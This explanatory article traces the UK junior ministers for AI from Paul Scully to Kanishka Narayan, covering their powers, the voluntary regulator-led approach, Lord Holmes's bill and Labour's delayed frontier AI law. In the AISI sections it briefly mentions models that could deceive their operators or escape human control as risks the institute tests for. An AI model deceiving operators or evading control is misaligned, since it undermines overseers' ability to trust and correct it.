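# UK junior ministers for AI, from Paul Scully to Kanishka Narayan

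## The post: who held it, what it covered and what it could decide

Between February 2023 and July 2026, five junior ministers answered to the UK Parliament for government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Paul Scully, Viscount Camrose and Saqib Bhatti served under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. Feryal Clark and then Kanishka Narayan served under Labour's Keir Starmer. All five worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in February 2023. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the department in July 2026 and promoted Narayan to a more senior AI post.

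MPs and peers repeatedly asked these ministers whether the law should bind the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. The Conservatives preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, while Labour promised a law for the developers. The office gave each of the five ministers only modest power over the matter.

### Ranks and powers

Departmental ministers in Britain hold one of three ranks. A secretary of state runs the department and normally sits in Cabinet, the group of senior ministers that settles government policy. Next are ministers of state, followed by parliamentary under-secretaries of state, the rank all five held. According to *Government ministers*, a guide by the think tank Institute for Government, the two lower ranks are constitutionally similar because both work on responsibilities that the secretary of state delegates, though ministers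 of state often get considerably more of them.

The October 2025 edition of the *Ministerial Code*, the prime minister's rulebook for UK ministers, makes the secretary of state "solely accountable to Parliament" for the department's powers. The secretary of state proposes each junior minister's duties and courtesy title, and the prime minister must agree to them in writing. Junior ministers supervise the day-to-day administration of the subjects assigned to them. If a junior minister disagrees with the permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, the secretary of state settles the matter.

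An under-secretary can make some decisions, mostly on individual cases and narrow questions, but has very little say over whether to legislate. Cabinet and its committees deal with matters that "raise major issues of strategy or policy", and a new law for frontier AI developers would almost certainly do so. An under-secretary could argue for such a law inside government, but could not promise one to Parliament unless more senior colleagues had agreed to it.

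The job is easy to overrate. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, led DSIT, but Rembold wrote in *Regulating AI in the UK* that the prime minister needed someone to lead the department and that Camrose got the call. The piece is a profile of Camrose for the American university where he took his master's degree.

The post can also be underrated. According to the Institute for Government's *Reshuffle dilemma*, junior ministers do "the bulk of the heavy lifting in Parliament", while secretaries of state appear briefly at the start and end of a bill. The institute also studied four long-running programmes, including Sure Start children's centres and automatic enrolment into pensions, and concluded that junior ministers played an important part in putting policy into practice. That work takes time, and the AI ministers did not get much. Ministers in general averaged 21 months in post between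 1997 and 2015, according to the institute's *Short tenure of a junior minister makes preparation vital*. Camrose, the longest-serving of the five AI ministers, had just under 16 months, and Bhatti had less than eight.

### How a position reaches Parliament

Under-secretaries spend much of their week answering parliamentary questions, replying to debates, steering bills through Parliament and giving evidence to committees. One former local government minister described the work to the Institute for Government as "the nuts and bolts".

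The secretary of state settles the position that the junior minister presents for the department, and takes it to Cabinet colleagues if it is important enough. Most white papers, which set out government policy, need that wider agreement before a department publishes them. Ministers may argue freely in private, but once they have reached a decision, the convention of collective responsibility obliges all of them to abide by it and vote for it or, as the Institute for Government puts it, "resign from office".

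Officials then put the position into words, most often in answers to written questions, which MPs and peers submit and a minister must answer on the public record. MPs asked over 300 of these on an average sitting day in the 2019 to 2021 Parliament, according to the Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021). Policy officials draft much of each answer, with help from lawyers or analysts where they need it, and the Civil Service advises them to keep some prepared lines ready. Departments aim to reply within five working days, and Parliament treats an ordinary Commons question as late after ten, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work*. The minister gives final approval, as the government confirmed in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. So Clark approved any written answer in her name, but she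 may not have written any of it. Peers address most of their written questions to the government as a whole rather than to a particular minister.

Oral questions give the minister more freedom. Each department answers questions in the Commons once every five sitting weeks. Officials draft the opening answer and try to guess the follow-ups, but the minister has to answer those on the spot. On 20 May 2026, for example, the MP Iqbal Mohamed told Narayan that voluntary commitments made through the government's AI testing institute were insufficient, and asked what concrete steps would lead to enforceable standards (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Narayan began his reply with the regulations that already apply to AI systems.

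Committee hearings are longer and more detailed, and ministers often bring an official. The Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that a deputy director of AI regulation from DSIT gave evidence alongside Camrose to the Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A statement by any of the five ministers is good evidence of what the government had decided by that date, but much weaker evidence of what the speaker thought. The Code also bars ministers from disclosing the individual views that colleagues took on the way to a decision. Personal opinion may show in emphasis, in an unscripted reply, or in what someone says after leaving office. But former ministers may still have a party line to follow. Camrose became an opposition spokesman on AI after the 2024 election ("I used to have to answer the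 questions, now I get to ask them," he told Rembold), which gave him a different one. When two ministers word the same point differently, the policy may have changed, but there may also be a new secretary of state, or a different official may have written the draft.

### The five ministers and their briefs

Sunak set up DSIT on 7 February 2023. Freeman (2023) announced the same day, in *Minister of State*, that he had been appointed to the new department under Donelan. DSIT took over work from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which Sunak broke up, and from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Scully moved from the latter and kept much of his old job. His earlier brief already included the Office for AI, the unit then in charge of AI policy, according to the UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy*.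 Camrose joined DSIT a month later. *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023), a notice from CITMA, the trade mark attorneys' professional body, described his role as newly created.

The dates below come from the UK government's biographies (*Paul Scully*, *Viscount Camrose*, *Saqib Bhatti MP*, *Feryal Clark MP* and *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*), except Clark's last day, which comes from the UK Parliament register of members' posts.

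| Minister | Exact title | House | Dates | Secretary of State | Listed duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Scully | Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy) | Commons | 7 February to 13 November 2023 | Michelle Donelan | Online safety; digital regulation; digital skills and inclusion; tech policy; international tech strategy; economic security, including semiconductors; digital identity; supporting the AI programme in the Commons |
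| Viscount Camrose | Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Intellectual Property) | Lords | 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024 | Michelle Donelan | Supporting the AI programme in the Lords; cyber; intellectual property; Geospatial Commission; Ordnance Survey; all DSIT business in the Lords |
| Saqib Bhatti | Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy) | Commons | 13 November 2023 to 5 July 2024 | Michelle Donelan | As for Scully, with the AI Safety Institute |
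| Feryal Clark | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government | Commons | 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025 | Peter Kyle | AI Safety (later Security) Institute; AI regulation; AI transparency and ethics; AI opportunities; review of large-scale computing; cybersecurity; digital public services; Digital Centre of Government; digital identity; Copyright Tribunal; Intellectual Property Office; corporate minister |
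| Kanishka Narayan | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety) | Commons | 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 | Liz Kendall | AI opportunities; AI Security Institute; Intellectual Property Office; semiconductors; tech for growth; online safety |

Chloe Smith was secretary of state for part of 2023, covering Donelan's maternity leave. Scully and Bhatti held the same junior post one after the other, and the government published a single list of duties for it, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*. That list includes the AI Safety Institute, which was set up only in the month Scully left, so it is a more reliable guide to Bhatti's work than to Scully's.

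Oddly, the minister with "AI" in his title under the Conservatives could not speak in the Commons. Ministers answer in the House they belong to, and Camrose was a hereditary peer. MPs who wanted to press the government on AI in the Commons had to question Scully, later Bhatti, or Donelan herself. Scully and Bhatti were also responsible for online safety and semiconductors, among other things, and Scully was Minister for London throughout. *The Viscount Camrose*, a speaker profile from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, lists a brief that was hardly narrower, because Camrose handled all DSIT business in the Lords. Both posts were described as "supporting" the delivery of the AI programme in the minister's own House, which is consistent with the secretary of state directing it.

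Labour ended the split with Clark, who had AI in her title and sat in the Commons. She was also the only one of the five ministers with "AI regulation" among her listed duties, in the UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*. She left the government in the reshuffle of September 2025, when Kendall replaced Kyle. Computer Weekly reported Narayan's appointment to the department before his portfolio was confirmed. His list of duties, in the UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, dropped AI regulation and added online safety, a large subject with a contentious new law to implement. The omission is weak evidence that he lost responsibility for AI regulation, because he continued to answer for it in the Commons, including when Mohamed challenged him in May 2026, and these lists are brief summaries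 with no legal force.

### Two "first" AI ministers

The same looseness explains why two of the five can each claim to be Britain's first AI minister. London Tech Week's conference biography, *Viscount Camrose Jonathan Berry*, calls him "the UK's first Minister for AI". Three years later, the headline of the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026) called Narayan the "first dedicated AI Minister".

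Matt Warman had AI among his duties before either Camrose or Narayan. As an under-secretary in 2020 and 2021, he had "Tech growth policy and AI" on his list of responsibilities in the UK government's *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Infrastructure)*, below broadband and cyber security. Camrose was the first minister with AI in his title, alongside intellectual property. Narayan's claim to be first rests on the job he took on 20 July 2026, when he became Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence), with no second subject in his title and an invitation to attend Cabinet. Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026) is more exact in calling him the first at cabinet level. As an under-secretary, he had been the third minister with AI in his title, after Camrose and Clark.

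### The AI Security Institute

The institute on Bhatti's, Clark's and Narayan's lists is the government's own team for testing advanced AI. Donelan's department launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, and the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both names are abbreviated to AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or deceiving their operators, carry out safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and academics. The paper also said that AISI would not be a regulator, would not declare any system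 safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions, and that companies would share information with it voluntarily. Its access to models therefore depends on the agreement of the companies that make them. A developer that refused to let AISI test a model would break no law, and if testers found something alarming, they could warn the company and ministers but could not stop the release.

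## Regulating AI through existing regulators: Scully, Camrose and Bhatti, 2023 to 2024

Scully and Camrose had been at DSIT for only a few weeks when, on 29 March 2023, Donelan published the policy that they, and later Bhatti, had to defend. Her white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), left existing regulators to deal with AI wherever people used it. It proposed no new regulator, no separate rules for the companies that built the underlying models and, initially, no new law.

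### The white paper and its five principles

Donelan wanted regulators to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. Each regulator would work out what these required in its own field. In her view, the rules should apply to uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. She gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice.

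A central function inside government would support the regulators by monitoring risks across the economy, looking for gaps between their remits, helping firms try out new products, and checking whether the arrangement was working.

The principles had no legal force. DSIT expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them once Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if regulators applied them well without it. The duty would have bound regulators, not developers. A company training a frontier model still had to obey general laws such as data protection law, but nothing in the plan required it to test the model for dangerous abilities or report the results.

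### Scully on pauses and Terminators

The day after the government published the white paper, an MP asked it to respond to "Pause giant AI experiments", an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The letter's signatories wanted AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

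Scully began his answer of 17 April, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by casting doubt on the letter. He wrote that some of the signatures were in question, that some of the researchers it cited had apparently raised concerns, and that it was not aimed expressly at the UK. He then claimed that the planned central risk function was "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. This was true of the signatories' milder requests, such as shared safety protocols, but he gave no view on the pause itself.

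Scully was more forthcoming at a technology conference in June, a week after several AI firms had warned that the technology could threaten human existence. He said that both a dystopian and a utopian future were possible, but that people who talked only about "some, rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing in medical research and on climate change. BBC News' *Technology minister urges caution on AI 'Terminator' warnings* also quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who sounded more open to binding rules than Scully and told the same event that the most powerful systems might need a safety licence before being deployed.

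Scully made his fullest statement on 29 June 2023, in reply to a Commons debate. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he accepted that AI brought "unique risks" and that governments should play a part in making it safe and transparent. He also acknowledged worries about intellectual property and creative work. He left frontier systems to the international summit that Sunak had announced for the autumn. The Labour MP Dawn Butler had complained that the government was letting the technology develop unchecked, and others thought the white paper already out of date. Scully answered that the white paper's flexibility kept it current and that industry supported it. He proposed no obligation on developers, then or at any other point in these exchanges, expecting the white paper and international talks to deal with the risks.

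### Camrose: evidence before law

Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 put frontier models at the centre of DSIT's work, and Camrose had to explain why concern about them did not lead to a law. The week before the summit, he told a podcast that most research on AI safety came from the AI labs themselves, and that they could not go on "marking their homework". Critics of the policy shared this view. Camrose used it to argue for AISI, which Sunak had just announced.

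PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill* quotes the AI minister asking for "very, very targeted" rules, made quickly and only in response to observable evidence. He did not want to repeat the Online Safety Bill's passage into law, which had taken about six years. He also compared public anxiety about AI to the alarm over genetically modified crops, which he thought had led to the "arguably wrong decision" to restrict a technology that turned out safer than people feared.

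On 14 November 2023, after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, the Labour peer Lord Bassam asked whether Britain would legislate for something similar. Camrose replied that the government was "by no means anti legislation", only against legislation "developed in advance of fully understanding the implications of the technology" (Hansard, 2023). The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether he was embarrassed that ministers seemed keener to regulate London's pedicabs than AI. Camrose said he was not. He cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who had likened regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925, although Parliament had already passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920.

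Lord Browne of Ladyton, also Labour, made the more practical objection that British companies would follow American and European rules anyway in order to sell there, leaving Britain with other countries' regulation and none of its own. Camrose answered that British rules would fit with those of other countries and that AI was already subject to data protection, equality, competition and human rights law. He was right about existing law, but most of it applies to whoever uses an AI system, and Bassam had asked about the firms that build the most powerful ones.

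Two weeks later Camrose gave evidence to the Lords inquiry into large language models. Baroness Stowell, the chair, suggested that the government had shifted its emphasis from opportunity to safety since March. Camrose agreed that "the tone, if not the substance" of the white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but maintained that the content had always been balanced.

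He conceded more on legislation. He suspected that binding requirements on both regulators and companies would "inevitably" come, but he gave no timetable. Until then he relied on the voluntary agreements from Bletchley. He said the largest labs would hand over their safety plans and models for evaluation under these agreements. He thought the government would learn from this what sort of intervention worked, and that the industry would stay cooperative. Nearly all the companies on his list were American, though it also included Mistral AI of France, and no Chinese company had signed up with the UK.

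At a session of the Communications and Digital Select Committee, the Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a business would face if it declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said that the business might be breaking an existing rule. If no existing rule applied, he said, the refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate, and to "move quickly to do so".

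### The conditions for binding rules

On 6 February 2024, Donelan published the government's response to its consultation. The response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators. It added £10 million to improve the regulators' expertise and a steering committee to coordinate them. The department also asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April.

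More importantly, DSIT admitted in the response that frontier AI, which it called "highly capable general-purpose" AI, did not fit within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the people who designed and trained it. DSIT gave an invented example in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, built on a model that a foreign company trained on biased employment data. The tool unfairly rejects a Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. The law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, and sometimes the supplier. The model's developer will probably escape liability, even though it may be best placed to fix the fault.

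DSIT doubted voluntary promises too. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It therefore expected every country to want mandatory rules for these developers eventually, and suggested picking out the relevant models by the computing power used to train them and by their results on tests of risky capabilities. But it would consider binding measures only if:

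- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- ministers had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- they were confident that new rules would cut the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

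These five questions are sensible to ask before passing any law, but they are a weak trigger for action because DSIT attached no measure or date to any of them and left ministers to judge them all. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) reported that the government had recognised for the first time that voluntary commitments might not be enough. Camrose had said much the same to the Lords committee ten weeks earlier, but his remarks received less publicity.

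In the same document DSIT gave up on a voluntary code for copyright, the other half of Camrose's brief. AI developers train their models on large amounts of text, images and music, and many writers, artists and publishers objected that developers had not asked or paid them. Camrose wanted the two sides to agree a code by the end of 2023, and the Intellectual Property Office ran a working group to draft it. In November he told the committee that copying protected work without permission or a legal exception was infringement, but he would not commit the government to a formal statement of how the law applied to AI training, because the circumstances varied so much. By February the group had failed to agree on a code, and DSIT said that ministers would take over the talks.

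Camrose had said in November that if the talks failed he would consider other means, possibly including legislation, but the Conservatives left office without legislating. The copyright dispute was harder than safety testing in one respect, because any deal would have cost one side money. Still, it shows that a voluntary process can take a year and leave the original problem unresolved.

### Lord Holmes's bill

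Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, tried to speed up regulation with a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. He explained it to the Lords on 22 March 2024 (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). The bill would have created an AI Authority to check whether existing regulators and laws could cope with AI and to identify gaps. It would also have put principles drawn largely from the white paper into law. Organisations would have needed an AI responsible officer, though in a small firm that person could have had other duties too. Suppliers would have had to label products and services that used AI, and developers would have had to tell the authority about any third-party data and intellectual property they used. Ministers could have created offences and fines by regulation.

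Holmes asked what happened to someone if an AI system wrongly rejected them for a job, a loan or a liver transplant, perhaps without them knowing AI was involved. He argued that principles good enough for the white paper should be put into law.

Camrose rejected nearly every part of this as premature. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), he said that a team within DSIT could do the authority's coordinating work for now, although the government might later move it elsewhere. He argued that compulsory AI officers would be a disproportionate burden for most uses of AI, and that labelling technology had not yet proved workable at scale. He still expected a legal duty on regulators to consider the principles, after a trial period without one.

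Camrose's point about burdens was fair, because Holmes's bill went far beyond frontier AI and covered ordinary businesses that used the technology. But he thought it too soon to require responsible officers "even for these most capable systems", so he would have given the same answer to a bill limited to frontier AI.

More than 20 peers supported the bill, according to IAPP's *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords*. They had different reasons. Viscount Chandos, from the Labour benches, called Sunak's position incoherent because the prime minister had warned of an existential threat and then said that no new regulatory body was needed. The crossbencher Baroness Kidron quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had described the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands", meaning that it was funding work to watch for risks without taking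 the powers to stop them. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, had searched the government's papers for a list of all the regulators and what they covered but could not find one, even though the policy depended entirely on existing regulators.

Stowell did not support the bill. She opposed a new authority and feared that extensive rules would protect the big technology firms from smaller competitors. Even so, she wanted "proper safety tests for the riskiest models".

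Hansard's *Third Reading* records the bill's final Lords stage on 10 May. Holmes found it strange that a summit as successful as Bletchley had produced only a voluntary code. Labour's Lord Leong promised binding regulation. Camrose said the government was not ruling out a new law but its approach was "still the right one for now". Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that Britain was losing momentum after Sunak's early lead. Camrose pointed to the second AI summit, which the UK was about to co-host with South Korea. He said he would rather wait for legislation on specific risks than have "blanket legislation that goes to all of them".

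The Lords passed the bill. *‘Deeper understanding’ of AI risks is needed before new laws* (Wheeler, 2024) explained that it then needed time in the Commons, which it never got. Sunak called a general election on 22 May, and the bill fell when the parliamentary session ended two days later.

### Bhatti and the Seoul commitments

Bhatti left little record on AI because his tenure was short, Camrose handled the Holmes bill, and Donelan led on the subject in the Commons. Hansard's *AI* (2024) shows that Donelan, as secretary of state, gave the opening answer when four MPs asked in April 2024 what the government was doing to regulate AI. Bhatti's own statements were close to Camrose's position but more enthusiastic about the economic benefits.

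Bhatti's longest discussion of regulation was with the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal cross-party body, on 26 February 2024. The group published what it calls a "creative transcript", which leaves things out and twice has Bhatti describing himself as secretary of state, so its exact wording should be treated with some caution. In APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), he accepted that binding measures would come eventually but said that introducing them at that point would risk derailing progress. Clement-Jones asked how a voluntary system could work when regulators had no real power to enforce it. Bhatti replied that he was very confident in the approach. He added that a European Parliament negotiator on the EU's AI law had told him, to his surprise, that the British had got it right.

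Zoe Webster, who ran AI at the telecoms company BT, told him that suppliers struggled to answer even basic questions about the AI systems they were trying to sell her. She wanted mandatory reporting, and wanted ministers to make the Bletchley commitments compulsory "sooner rather than later". Her evidence complicates all three ministers' claim that industry backed the government's approach. BT welcomed much of it, but a company that builds products on other firms' models has its own reasons to want obligations placed on those firms.

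Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what rules for frontier developers might look like. Bhatti referred him to the February response and warned that the government would "not stand idly by" if developers left the voluntary process, but did not say what it would do.

On 23 May, the day after Sunak called the election, Bhatti reported to the Commons on the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies, including one from China, had promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies would define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". He was also enthusiastic about AISI, which had carried out its first tests on models before their release and was opening an office in San Francisco.

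In Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Chris Bryant, for Labour, asked whether companies were "still marking their own homework", a practice Camrose had said must stop. He also asked whether the firms at Bletchley had kept their promises and shared their models with AISI before deployment. Bhatti agreed that the commitments were voluntary and repeated that ministers would legislate "when the time is right". He did not say whether the companies had kept their promises, so MPs knew that AISI had tested some models but not whether any company had withheld one.

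### Was it right to wait?

Camrose told the Lords committee that frontier AI was "fully understood by precisely nobody", which was the best argument for waiting to legislate. Detailed rules on how to build a safe model might have aimed at the wrong dangers or gone out of date before they came into force. The voluntary route was also faster. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the DSIT official who appeared beside him, pointed out that AISI could start work at once, whereas legislation takes a while. A bill introduced after Bletchley might well not have become law before the election, and AISI would have had to recruit its testers with or without one.

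Ministers' lack of evidence was a much weaker argument against requiring companies to disclose what they knew. A duty to report on the most powerful models, or to let AISI test them, would have produced some of that evidence without requiring ministers to decide in advance what a safe model looked like. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that the United States was starting to explore mandatory reporting for the most powerful systems. Camrose had told peers the previous November that Britain was "very closely aligned" with the American approach, but the two countries differed on mandatory reporting.

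The fallback plan might also have been too slow. Camrose and Bhatti both implied that the government would legislate if a company stopped cooperating, but Camrose's own example of how Parliament regulates technology had taken about six years. Governments can legislate much faster in an emergency, but DSIT had published no draft bill to start from, and the company could have released its model in the meantime.

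Critics had a stronger case about frontier developers than about AI in general. Holmes asked what ministers would know in 12 months that they did not know already. They would probably learn little about recruitment or lending, where the harms were familiar and regulators existed. But the white paper's method also had the best chance of working in those areas, provided that somebody checked for gaps. DSIT had few people to do this. In February 2024 Bhatti told an MP that ten officials worked in the central AI risk function, out of roughly 200 in AI policy and AISI (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

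Ministers also did not introduce the smallest legal measure available to them, a duty on regulators to have regard to the five principles. DSIT had anticipated the duty in March 2023 and Camrose still anticipated it a year later, but it had not reached Parliament when the Conservatives lost office in July 2024.

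## Feryal Clark and the promised law on frontier AI, 2024 to 2025

Labour took office in July 2024 promising a law on frontier AI, of the kind the Conservatives had put off. Clark became minister for AI and digital government five days after the election and answered MPs' questions about the law for the next 14 months. When she left, the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation it had promised to hold first.

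### The promise

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. The King's Speech of 17 July, which ministers write and the monarch reads out to announce planned laws, was more cautious. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. The official text names a bill alongside the promise on employment rights but not the one on AI. Many people had expected a full AI bill, according to Euronews (2024).

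The background notes did not explain what the law would contain either, as the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Kyle had been more specific in opposition, saying in February 2024 that Labour would legally require AI companies to share information about their testing.

Kyle gave more detail on 26 July, in a written statement mostly about the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy he had asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to draw up. UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) lists Kyle, not Clark, as the statement's author and shows that Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, another junior minister at DSIT, repeated it in the Lords. Kyle wrote that the law would cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, concentrate on future systems, and create no new rules for people and organisations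 that used AI. A hospital that bought an AI tool to read scans would have had no new duties, but the company that trained the underlying model might have. The law would also put AISI on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit. A consultation would follow "shortly".

In December, Kyle told MPs that he planned to write the companies' existing voluntary code into law without changing its terms (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He also planned to make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, so that no minister, "including me", could play political games with it.

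A statutory footing would have made AISI harder to abolish, but would not necessarily have let it order a company to do anything. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper written with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, recommended making AISI independent but not a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it if it regulated them. Under that model, Parliament would set binding rules for developers and another body would enforce them. Kyle did not tell the committee which body that would be.

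On 15 January 2025, Clark wrote in a parliamentary answer that the government still intended to introduce "new, binding requirements" on a handful of companies and place AISI on a permanent footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government also told the Commons science committee that it agreed on the need for AI-specific legislation and would consult "shortly", the same word it had used six months earlier.

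### From promise to Act

Clark had told MPs in October 2024 that the government would consult the public before presenting its proposals to Parliament, according to UK Parliament's record. Most bills do not legally need a consultation, but ministers had promised one. Officials would then analyse the replies, Kyle would settle the policy with Cabinet colleagues and secure a place for the bill in the legislative programme, and government lawyers would draft it. Each House would debate the bill's principles, examine it in detail and vote on it, and both would have to agree on the same text before it could become an Act. Donelan told MPs in December 2023 that legislating took about a year on average, according to evidence published by UK Parliament.

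The government had not published a frontier AI bill by July 2025. On 11 February, Lord Vallance, the science minister, told MPs that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what it might look like (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). On 21 July he told peers that the government was still preparing the consultation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ministers may have agreed more in private, but they had not published any proposals for Parliament or the companies to examine.

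### A new name for AISI

Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025. He explained in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better described what the institute's staff had always done. They worked on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. They did not rule on free speech, or on what counted as bias or discrimination, which other DSIT teams handled.

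AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with defence scientists and the national security agencies. Kyle also wanted AISI to test models from any country. He still raised the older concern about AI escaping human control, citing a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

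So the new name is poor evidence that AISI had abandoned safety research. The Tony Blair Institute had, however, cautioned in its paper against describing AISI's role purely in national security terms, because many of the risks depend on how people use a model after its release. In his statement, Kyle also omitted the plan to put AISI on a statutory footing. Vallance had repeated that plan to MPs less than two weeks earlier, but Clark did not mention it in her later answers.

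### What MPs asked and what Clark answered

Clark had studied bioinformatics, according to London Tech Week's *Feryal Clark*. She also had a large job in digital government. UKAuthority reported when she was appointed that DSIT had taken over the Government Digital Service and two other technology teams from the Cabinet Office. In January 2025 the department announced a plan to use technology to save £45 billion across the public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall appointed tech secretary*. Kyle also led this work, which was a more immediate priority for him than the AI bill. He told MPs in December 2024 that he had stopped departments spending more than £1 million on any non-critical digital project without central approval.

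Clark's written answers are the best record of what she told Parliament about the frontier AI law. The table shows them beside the questions. UK Parliament and Parallel Parliament published their full texts.

| Date of answer | What the MP asked about | What Clark wrote about a new law | When the government would consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2024 | When the consultation would appear | Targeted requirements on developers and a stronger role for AISI | "Shortly" |
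| 15 January 2025 | New laws on AI safety and responsible use | Binding requirements on developers and a permanent footing for AISI | No mention |
| 28 March 2025 | Transparency and accountability rules for advanced AI | Legislation would build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments | "In due course" |
| 31 March 2025 | Regulatory powers for AISI | The government would legislate | "In due course" |
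| 12 June 2025 | A regulator for AI | Regulation at the point of use for most AI, with proposals for the most advanced systems | "In due course" |
| 7 July 2025 | The timetable for the consultation | The consultation would be on AI legislation | "Later this year" |
| 8 July 2025 | Compulsory testing before release | The government would legislate and keep its manifesto commitment | No mention |
| 14 July 2025 | How regulators had helped innovation | Regulation at the point of use only | No mention |
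| 18 July 2025 | Statutory powers for AISI | Regulation at the point of use only | No mention |
| 18 July 2025 | Regulating AI at the point of use or in development | Regulation at the point of use only | No mention |
| 1 September 2025 | An independent AI regulator | Regulation at the point of use only | No mention |

On 31 March, an MP asked whether ministers had considered giving AISI regulatory powers, and whether these could include oversight of frontier models, safety testing and enforcement. Clark's reply, published by UK Parliament, confirmed that the government wanted to legislate and would support and expand AISI, but did not say whether AISI would have any of these powers.

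On 8 July an MP asked Clark whether AI companies would have to test their models before releasing them. Clark again promised legislation, then described AISI's testing of models from the leading labs (UK Parliament). But AISI tested those models by agreement with the companies, whereas the MP had asked about a requirement.

On 10 July an MP asked whether ministers planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark replied on 18 July that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). She did not mention AISI or legislation. She sent the same paragraph that day to an MP who had asked about regulating AI during development. Officials seem to have been reusing a prepared text, since it had also appeared on 14 July in reply to a question about regulators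 and innovation, which it suited much better.

The paragraph was consistent with the promise, because "most" AI systems leaves room for a separate law on the few most powerful models. Three days later, Vallance confirmed that the government was still working on one. But the omission was probably not accidental. MPs asked Clark twice that summer about creating an AI regulator. In June she described regulation at the point of use and then the proposals for the most advanced systems. In her answer of 1 September, she described only regulation at the point of use.

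None of these answers gave a date for a bill, specified which companies it would cover or made clear whether AISI would be able to require access to a model. Clark's most specific date for the consultation was "later this year".

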